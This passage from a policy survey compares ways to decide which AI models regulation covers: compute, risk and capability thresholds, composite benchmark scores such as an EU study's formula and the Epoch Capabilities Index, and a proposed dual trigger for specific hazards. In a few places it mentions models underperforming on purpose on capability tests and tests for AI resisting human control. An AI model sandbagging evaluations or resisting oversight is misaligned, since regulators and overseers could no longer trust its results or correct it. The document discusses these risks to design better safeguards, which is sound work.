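Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference year. Using it would correct for the way a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year, has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 and would exceed a threshold of 10^25. However, the size of the efficiency gain depends on the performance measure that researchers choose. If they choose prediction error, effective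 compute is hardly a better indicator of danger than raw compute, and if they choose a benchmark, it has the benchmark's faults. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising and suitable for companies' internal use, but they advise regulators not to use it yet.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by purpose. A compute threshold selects models for scrutiny and early precautions. A capability threshold determines when a developer must add safeguards or pause. A risk threshold sets the highest probability of a given harm that society will accept.

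Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds for AI mainly to set capability thresholds. Officials or companies would first decide how much added risk of, say, a biological attack is tolerable. Analysts would then map the steps from a model's abilities to such an attack and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit without added safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold. The EU's AI Act lacks a reasoned way to choose a passing score for a benchmark, and this method could supply one. It would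 also help regulators treat different hazards consistently. Without a common limit on risk, a threshold for hacking ability and one for biological knowledge could permit very different amounts of danger.

The risk estimate is the weak point, because past incidents supply little data and analysts have to rely on models and expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues mention the option of asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack: the idea, the acquisition of material, its magnification, its formulation and its release. If an analyst multiplies five such probabilities and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 2^5, or 32, in either direction. A true risk of one in a million might come out as high as one in 31,000 or as low as one in 32 million.

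Companies also have a reason to prefer low risk estimates if these allow them to release a model. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and would rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

### Hooker's objections to a fixed number

Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

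Part of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Within two years, the average score of the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. She also notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. By the standard formula, a model with a twentieth of the parameters takes just as much compute if its developer trains it on twenty times as many tokens.

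Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, but a legislator choosing a threshold needs to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Researchers have a poor record of predicting this, and they often fit their scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. She adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

A single compute threshold also applies equally to models with different compute needs. Multilingual models need extra compute for each language, so a threshold can penalise developers for supporting more languages. Biological models need far less compute, so the 2023 American executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. This lower threshold can be both too broad and too easy to avoid. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without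 clearly presenting more risk than earlier models, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

She also points out that compute thresholds treat two models with equal compute the same, even if only one has had safety training. Most of the proposed additions share this fault. Training cost and user numbers, for example, do not show whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

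Hooker proposes replacing a fixed threshold with audits of roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. The index could include compute, tests for the specific dangers a government names, and a measure of general quality. Regulators could rank models within groups, such as general-purpose and biological models, and change the index as their concerns change. The threshold would adjust automatically, and auditors would have a predictable workload for models already in use.

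She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises with wages. But if incomes became more equal, the number of people below the poverty line could fall to zero, whereas the top 5% always contains 5% of the models, however safe or dangerous they are. The number of audits also depends on which models are counted. With 200 models in a year, the regulator would audit 10 to 20, but with 2,000 it would audit 100 to 200, even if all the added models were small and harmless. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would qualify, because the ranking depends on what others release.

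Heim and Koessler mention another moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Developers could forecast this one somewhat better. However, one exceptionally large training run would raise the threshold for everyone else and could suddenly exempt several leading models from regulatory duties.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Hooker mainly objects to using compute as the only indicator of risk, and Heim and Koessler do not want compute to decide which safeguards a model needs. They still disagree about which models should be examined. If compute alone decides that, a small but dangerous model will never be given the better tests that both sides favour.

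Some of her complaints are about vague counting rules, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled several of these points for the EU, including how to treat synthetic data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, repeats the call for clearer counting rules, complementary criteria and thresholds that change over time. It also warns that compute thresholds could draw safety staff away from near-term risks. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover.

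### Matching the criterion to the purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics and policy experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, starts from what legislators want to achieve. It sorts possible thresholds into four groups and compares each with existing law:

- Developer-level properties, such as the number of employees. American workplace rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from some injury records.
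- Cost-level properties, such as the money or compute that goes into a model. The report's comparison is with the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year.
- Model-level properties, such as a score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. American law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.
- Impact-level properties, such as the number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

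The comparisons with pollution and lead make the AI criteria seem more closely tied to harm than they are. A lead test measures the poison itself, and a plant's emissions are the pollution that the law is meant to limit. Compute is only loosely related to harm, and even a good test of hacking measures an ability that causes harm only if someone misuses it.

By default, the report recommends the threshold that matches the legislature's intent. It suggests a threshold based on head count or revenue if the aim is to protect start-ups, on test results for a particular ability if the aim is to discourage misuse of that ability, and on a measure of impact if the aim is to prevent large-scale disruption. A legislature with several aims could follow this advice by attaching a different threshold to each duty.

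The choice of criterion also depends on when it can be measured. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that test results exist only after development and measures of impact only after deployment. A late trigger gives developers less time to prepare and cannot support duties that apply at an earlier stage. For legislators worried about misuse, the report recommends capability tests by default. If they also want the developer to protect the model during training, they need a criterion that is available earlier, and compute can stand in for the test result.

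The table combines these writers' arguments. They discuss training cost, developer size and deployment context only briefly, so several entries in those rows are inferences from how the criterion works. None assesses energy use separately. The California report only lists it alongside money, data and computation as a resource that goes into a model.

| Criterion | When it is available | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | Whom it burdens | Which harm it tracks |
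|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before training | Cloud companies, from records of chip use | Distil a larger model, or shift computation to the time of use | Well-funded developers; multilingual models more than others | Dangerous general capability, indirectly |
| Training cost | As an estimate before training | Auditors and suppliers | Choose a favourable price or leave out some expenses | Well-funded developers | Much the same as compute |
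| Developer's revenue or staff | Every year, whatever the model | Auditors and tax authorities | Place the model in a small separate company | Large companies, including those with harmless models | None directly; it measures ability to bear the duties |
| Capability tests | After training, or partly during it | Evaluators with access to the model | Underperform on purpose, or choose convenient tests | Every developer that must run them, small ones most | Misuse of the ability tested |
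| Number of users | Usually after release | Hosting and distribution services | Divide users among several versions | Popular services, even with modest models | Accidents on a large scale, dependence and some misuse |
| Deployment context | Often only when a customer chooses a use | Regulators of the sector | Describe a sensitive use as a minor one | Organisations that use AI in sensitive fields | Wrong or discriminatory decisions |
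| Risk estimate | At any stage, with great uncertainty | Regulators with their own analysts | Make optimistic assumptions | Every developer that must produce one | Expected harm, directly |

### Capability before release or harm from use

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and questioned its use of cost and computation. Shortly afterward, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that no existing model has but an upcoming one might. A regulator would set the threshold just above the compute of the largest current models and require tests of any model above it. The regulator would restrict only the models that proved dangerous, and raise the threshold if none did.

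According to Transformer, testing every new model instead would mean thousands of pointless evaluations and ruin many start-ups. The article rejects user numbers and demonstrated impact because they come too late, and spending because it correlates less closely with performance than compute does. The objection to spending is weak, since the article itself relies on a close correlation between compute and cost, and developers know their training budgets early. The article ends by accepting a mixed rule, which would cover models above a certain compute or cost and any others with similar capabilities.

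The opposing view focuses on people whom AI systems already affect. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that risk comes from how an institution uses a system, on whom and with what safeguards. Her examples include a small language model that screens asylum applications and the simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. She would keep compute as one input among many, alongside capability evaluations, impact assessments, thresholds that move with the best current models, and separate requirements for fields such as health care and criminal justice.

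Two hypothetical models show where these positions conflict. The first is a very large unreleased model with strong hacking skills, which thieves might copy. A user threshold misses it because it has no users, while a compute threshold applies in time to require better security. The second is a middling model inside a phone assistant with 100 million users. A compute threshold may miss it, but a user threshold covers it, and the law can still prevent much of the harm because it builds up during use.

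The third example, the asylum screener, costs little, uses little compute and energy, has modest test scores and may serve a single office. Every criterion that legislators might add to a model threshold would miss it. Only a rule about the use itself, such as the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, would cover it. Van der Geest's strongest examples therefore support rules for particular uses more than they support a different trigger for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need use-specific rules.

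The asylum screener also shows why the number of users alone is not an adequate measure of societal integration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that impact depends on how AI is used as well as how much, and lists employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as areas where AI can affect people's life chances.

One law can contain several triggers, so legislators do not have to choose between the two aims, but they do have to divide limited staff and money. Van der Geest fears that compute thresholds direct attention to speculative dangers while existing harms continue. A reply based on the Transformer article would be that some dangers must be prevented on the first attempt. This is especially true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall those copies, so a duty that begins at a certain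 number of users may begin too late to prevent misuse. The developer also may not know how many users the model has, though the California report suggests that companies hosting such models could publish figures on downloads and use.

A factual disagreement also remains. Transformer's plan works only if new dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most compute, while Hooker's evidence mostly concerns small models that later overtake older, larger ones. Both can happen, in which case a compute threshold would detect a new danger when it first appeared but miss it as it spread to smaller models. The Transformer article explicitly sets that later stage aside. Van der Geest cites DeepSeek's R1 as a reasoning model comparable to leading models despite using much less compute. An efficient model of that kind could cause trouble just by matching a leading model that was already dangerous.

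### What needs data

Whether to test models below a compute threshold depends on three quantities that none of these writers supplies. Let c be the cost of evaluating one model, p the chance that a model below the threshold is dangerous, and D the average damage that a regulator prevents by finding a dangerous one. Testing them all is worthwhile if p × D is greater than c. With invented figures of $1 million for c and $10 billion for D, the break-even chance is one in 10,000. Transformer's thousands of evaluations would be well worth their cost if the true chance is one in 1,000, but not if it is one in a million. The formula doesn't determine whether a start-up or the state should pay for them.

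Whether a compute threshold spares small developers also depends on how many models exceed the threshold and who makes them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year growing. If dozens of smaller developers make most of these models, rather than a few large companies, the threshold would lose one of its main advantages.

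The same unknowns make a compute threshold hard to update, since better algorithms can justify either lowering or raising it. To choose between them, a regulator would need to know how dangerous the models just below the threshold are and how many more developers a lower threshold would cover.

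## Studies that turn benchmark results into a single capability score

The EU's AI Act classifies models by capability but specifies no benchmark or passing score. A composite score, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number, could supply both. It could also identify models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed such a score for the European Commission's in-house science service in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

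The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the European study in October 2025, along with five others by outside experts, to inform enforcement of the Act. The study's conclusions are the three researchers' own, not the Commission's, and the researchers leave open whether their method is legally suitable for classifying models.

### How the European study calculates its score

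Hobbhahn and colleagues start by choosing benchmarks that researchers widely accept, that anyone can obtain, and that test either general ability or a skill the other benchmarks don't cover. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. They also exclude saturated benchmarks, meaning those on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

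Their trial uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics set) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For a real scheme, they would add samples from SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which require a model to use tools over many steps to repair software or build machine-learning systems.

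Next, they standardise the scores, because ten points on one benchmark can mean more than ten points on another. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score of all the models in the trial and divide by a measure of how widely the scores spread. A result of 0 means the model's score was average, and a result of 1 means it was above average by an amount equal to that measure.

Each model now has four standardised scores, which fix its position in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its capability score, and no other single direction preserves as much of the variation between models. In symbols:

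score = sum over the benchmarks of c × (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's result on a benchmark, m is the average result, s is the spread, and c is the benchmark's share in the direction. Once the researchers have settled m, s and c from their table of models, the sum reduces to one weight per benchmark and a constant:

score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × programming − 5.25

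The four words stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order, entered as fractions, so 76% becomes 0.76. GPQA-diamond has a larger weight because the models' results on it are closer together, so each point distinguishes them more. The weight does not imply that science is more important, and the four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, between 23% and 26% each.

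To set the cut-off, the authority picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to belong in the regulated class. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a cut-off of 0.99. They say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Officials have to make this choice on legal and political grounds, because the statistics can only rank the models.

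### The trial and two worked cases

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models. Nine reached the cut-off, including GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 3.11, and Meta's Llama 2 13B scored lowest, at −3.96. The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results, so the score leaves out nearly a third of the differences between models.

They also offer a simpler version, a plain average of the four results, which they expect to lose little accuracy. Their table supports this. GPT-4o's plain average is 0.638, and the same eight models score above it on both the plain average and the full formula. An authority could therefore use the plain average, which any company can follow, at least with benchmarks that behave like these four.

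DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show how the score and compute can disagree. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 55.1% on GPQA-diamond, 66.2% on MATH-level-5 and 88.4% on HumanEval:

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

The study's table gives 1.83, because the published weights are rounded. Llama scored 73.2%, 35.9%, 45.2% and 82.9%:

2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

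The table gives 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 is thus well above the GPT-4o cut-off, even though it was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European compute threshold. Llama was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but it falls below the cut-off.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
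| Score of at least 0.99 | Covered | Not covered |
| Both required | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either sufficient | Covered | Covered |

A rule that applies to models meeting either criterion would cover both of these models. A legislature that instead added a capability score as a second requirement, to shorten the list of regulated models, would have exempted the more capable model as well as the larger one.

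The result depends heavily on the reference model. If the authority had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, instead of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below the cut-off, and only o1-preview and o3-mini would have reached it. A rule accepting either compute or the capability score would then have covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, as compute alone does.

The score also depends on who runs the tests. Meta reports 51.1% for Llama on GPQA, about 15 points more than Hobbhahn and colleagues measured on GPQA-diamond. Using Meta's figure would add 3.27 × 0.152 ≈ 0.50 to Llama's score and raise it to about 1.02, just over the cut-off. This one disputed result is enough to change whether the law covers the model, though the questions may not be identical and a fair comparison would also use OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o.

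### Testing in stages

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money on plainly weak models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three stages of testing, with cutoffs they describe as illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass this stage take the more expensive tests and receive an overall score.

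In the study's table, 19 of the 33 models would stop after MMLU-Pro. Eleven models would reach the final stage if failing one of the second stage's two tests is enough to eliminate a model, or 13 if a model must fail both; the wording is unclear on this. All nine models at or above the GPT-4o cut-off reach the final stage under either rule, so the stages save work without changing the outcome.

This might not hold for a model with uneven abilities. A model that is excellent at using software tools but mediocre at general knowledge could be screened out at the first stage, before anyone tested the skill that made it worth regulating. The order of the tests therefore affects which dangers regulators can find.

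### How far to trust the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes in the data would alter the ranking. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models swap places. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means about 9 pairs have swapped.

When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results, tau was 0.97, and with errors of 5 points it was 0.91. For errors of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs. Removing any one benchmark left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. When the researchers dropped models at random and recalculated the formula, tau still averaged 0.81 with only three of the 33 models left.

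These are good results for a ranking, but a legal trigger also has to place individual models on the correct side of a cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94. If each of its four results carried an independent error of 2.5 points, its overall score would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 and would exceed a cut-off of 0.99 in about one test in three. GPT-4o would fall below its own score in about half of tests. An authority could treat scores near the cut-off as undecided and order a second test.

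The data are weaker than the ranking tests suggest. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and say that a real scheme would need to be much more rigorous. The clearest failure is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which came 31st of 33 with a score of −2.66, behind an 8-billion-parameter Llama, because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. Van der Geest's example of a model that matched the leaders with much less compute is DeepSeek-R1, so it would have escaped this capability test as well as a compute threshold.

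Other entries look wrong too. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 73% on MATH-level-5, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although Llama 2 7B scored only 8% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers filled a few gaps with statistical estimates, which may explain the 73% figure. Such errors can affect other models' scores, because the averages, spreads and weights in the formula are calculated from every model in the table.

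To prevent some of these problems, Hobbhahn and colleagues want regulators to publish exact test instructions, including how many times to run each benchmark. If a regulator uses the method a provider claims to have used and gets a substantially better result than the provider did, the regulator's result should count. This would also discourage providers from underperforming on purpose.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

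The European formula needs every model's result on the same set of benchmarks. That set will not stay useful for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. If a regulator replaced HumanEval with a harder programming test, the old formula would no longer work, and someone would have to run the new test on older models to keep them on the same scale.

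The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by linking benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken tests B and C. Their results on B allow a comparison between the two models, which in turn helps to show how hard A and C are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying equation:

expected result = σ(α × (C − D))

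C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, if α were 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. Far above or below the difficulty, the curve is nearly flat, so models with different capabilities get almost the same score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that test designers must therefore choose between measuring a narrow range of ability precisely and measuring a wide range roughly.

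A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI now calculates the public index from 41 benchmarks. The index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

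The index and the European score broadly agree. Six models appear in both the European table and a sample of estimates that Ho and colleagues print. Both methods rank o3-mini first, followed by o1-mini, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o. Only the order of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus differs, and these two are 0.01 apart on Ho and colleagues' scale. The agreement is encouraging, although the methods share some benchmarks and sometimes use different model settings.

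Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons, a measure based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. A straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. The index therefore predicts performance beyond the exam-style questions that make up much of its data. Neither measure shows how much harm a model could cause.

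A single number also hides differences in skill. Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that asks where a picture was taken, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the picture test. People are an extreme case. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA-type questions, whereas many models show the reverse, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

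### Problems with using the index as a trigger

Epoch AI calculates all models' scores together, so a model's score can shift slightly when new models or benchmarks are added, even if nobody has retested that model. Researchers can tolerate this, but a provider could become subject to legal duties because of somebody else's test results. A law could avoid the problem by naming a dated edition of the index, but that edition would go out of date.

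Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the organisation changed its statistical method in 2026 partly to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A regulator could use these estimates to impose heavy duties only when, for example, there is at least a 90% probability that a model exceeds the cut-off, and to require notification at a lower probability.

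Coverage is another difficulty. The index requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and some of its data come from developers' own reports, which may leave out tests where their models did poorly. Epoch AI counters this with its own tests and independent rankings. Developers usually want a high score now, but if a high score brought legal duties, some would have a reason to publish fewer results, and a model with only three would have no score. A regulator using a statutory index would need the power to demand access to models and test them directly.

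Specialised models can get a low general score even if they are very capable in their own field. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, which could support narrower triggers. The general score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Whoever selects the benchmarks for a statutory index would therefore also decide how much each skill counts.

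The law would also have to specify the model's settings. Ho and colleagues label their estimates with how much reasoning the model was allowed, such as "high" or "16K thinking". A test that permits long reasoning captures ability that a training-compute threshold misses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute rules, found none that imposes a duty based on how much computation a model uses when it runs. A capability score could partly address this omission, but only if the authority tests models with about as much computation as serious users will give them.

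Google DeepMind paid for the paper and employs two of its five authors, while Epoch AI, a private organisation, owns the index. If a government adopted the published scores, Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks would partly determine which companies the law covers. The code is public, so a government could run its own version instead.

### Proposals from 2026

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

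In the United States, Michelle Lopes Maldonado made the most direct case for a capability definition in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. The government would consult the private sector. She hopes to keep the regulated group small because she expects a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to cover far more models than intended. She does not name an index, a score or a timetable for updates, though these would determine whether the group stayed small.

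*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) considers the separate American plan for government access to models before release. It suggests a public compute or capability screen that changes over time, so that developers know whether they face a review, while the government keeps its detailed security tests secret. De Mooy compares this to export controls, where the government publishes the performance limits for hardware but not the methods officials use to assess it. A composite score could serve as such a screen, since it would reveal little about how the government tests for particular weapons or attacks.

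*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Neither definition specifies the benchmarks or how to combine them, so two auditors could disagree about whether a model was 11 or 13 months behind.

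*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the index differently, proposing a threshold for the automation of AI research based on how fast scores rise. A company would cross it if its models improved at more than five times a baseline rate. The paper applies this test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Anthropic's previous frontier model, released 61 days earlier, had scored 152, so the rate is (161 − 152) / 61 × 365, or about 54 points a year. This is 3.3 times the baseline. Because 61 days is a short interval, the paper also compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025, and gets 2.7 times the baseline. Both results are below the threshold.

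Over such a short interval, a few points can change the result greatly. If the score had been 166 instead of 161, the 61-day comparison would have given a little over five times the baseline and crossed the threshold. The scores came from Anthropic, which used a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so they can't be compared with the public index. A legal rule could not let each company calculate its own version of the index.

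### Fixed and moving cut-offs

Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date faster than the nine-month doubling time suggests. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their results range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction. At the sixfold rate, the best model a developer could train just below the threshold would gain about 0.3 units of capability each year, nearly twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

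A fixed capability cut-off would prevent this drift, but it would cover more models every year. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year. They list capability estimates for 17 well-known models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5. A permanent cut-off at GPT-4o's level, 1.77, would cover 13 of them. A cut-off that moved with the frontier, set one year's progress below GPT-5, would be 2.10 and cover nine. The four models no longer covered would be GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4.5, which scores 2.09 and came out less than six months before GPT-5.

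In the European study, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the test instructions and the cut-off every six months, and raising the cut-off so that it continues to separate the most advanced models from the rest. They accept that some models would then leave the regulated class. This follows the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the right to rebut the compute presumption can already have a similar effect for large models that are less capable than the leaders.

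Moving the cut-off would help regulators, who have limited staff, and would spare small companies from duties designed for the leading laboratories once an ability had become common. But which models were covered would depend heavily on the width of the margin. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A one-year margin would cover all ten, while a three-month margin could separate models in the group that users would find hard to tell apart. Developers would also find the cut-off as hard to predict as Hooker's yearly ranking.

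The main objection is that an older model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. If it could help a user plan a biological attack before, it still can. It may add less danger if the user can easily get the same help from a newer model. But newer models may have stronger safeguards, and the older model's provider would no longer have a legal duty to monitor misuse or protect the model's parameters from theft. The older model could then become the easier one to misuse.

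How much this matters probably depends on the hazard. Software companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find, so the model may become less useful to hackers over time. Societies cannot update their defences against a new pathogen nearly as quickly. A general capability score does not show which attacks have become easier to stop, because it measures a model's position relative to other models.

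A law could use different rules for entering and leaving the regulated class. The regulator would use a moving cut-off score to select new models for close examination, and would release a model only after rechecking its particular dangers. Alternatively, an overtaken model could lose the expensive duties, such as repeated evaluations, but keep the duties to secure its parameters and report serious incidents. Either arrangement would let the regulator focus on new models without treating age as evidence of safety. The regulated list would still grow, though more slowly than under a permanent cut-off, and the regulator would need tests of specific hazards to decide when a model could safely leave.

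## Tests for specific dangers and the reliability of test scores

A model can have a middling general score and still be very good at one dangerous task. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" for the AI Act's systemic-risk class, which combines a general capability test with benchmarks for specific harms. Vanschoren also worked on the European composite score and wrote this companion study for the same Commission science service.

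### How the dual trigger would work

Vanschoren takes four kinds of harm from a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models:

- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes such an attack or accident easier;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the targeted distortion of people's behaviour on a large scale;
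- loss of control, where people can no longer oversee a model that acts on its own.

Testing every model for all four would be expensive, so he suggests two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap set of general benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. A model that scored below a minimum and raised no warning signs would normally need no more tests. The other models, and any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would go on to rigorous tests for particular hazards. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum score, and officials would probably need to update the tests every six months.

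The proposal is unclear about whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. Vanschoren wants to find dangerous models that are behind the frontier in general ability, so meeting either condition would have to be enough. But his first tier includes no quick test for biology or hacking. A model with mediocre general ability but unusual knowledge of pathogens could therefore leave the process before anyone tested that knowledge, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. Adding a few biology and hacking questions to the first tier would make this less likely with little extra effort.

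The first tier also depends on the least developed tests. Vanschoren calls cybersecurity testing quite mature, but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one of his examples of a manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money, but success on this test may not predict success with people. For loss of control, he cites the time horizon, which measures ability but not whether a model would resist human control.

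### Why ability and danger come apart

Danger depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do and who can use it. A model with excellent results in mathematics and programming may present little danger if it reliably refuses harmful requests and only a few vetted customers have access. A weaker model may be more dangerous if it answers questions about pathogens that the better model refuses, or if specialist training has given it a skill that general benchmarks don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release.

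Many safety benchmarks measure refusals. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, sends a model prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 risk categories and records how often the model gives them. Vanschoren reports that many models do so more than 10% of the time. A regulator could use such a result to judge a developer's safeguards, but it would make a poor trigger for regulation by itself. A developer could take a capable model out of the regulated class by training it to refuse. The developer would then have no legal duty to keep the refusals working or to prevent theft of the model, and a thief could remove the refusals.

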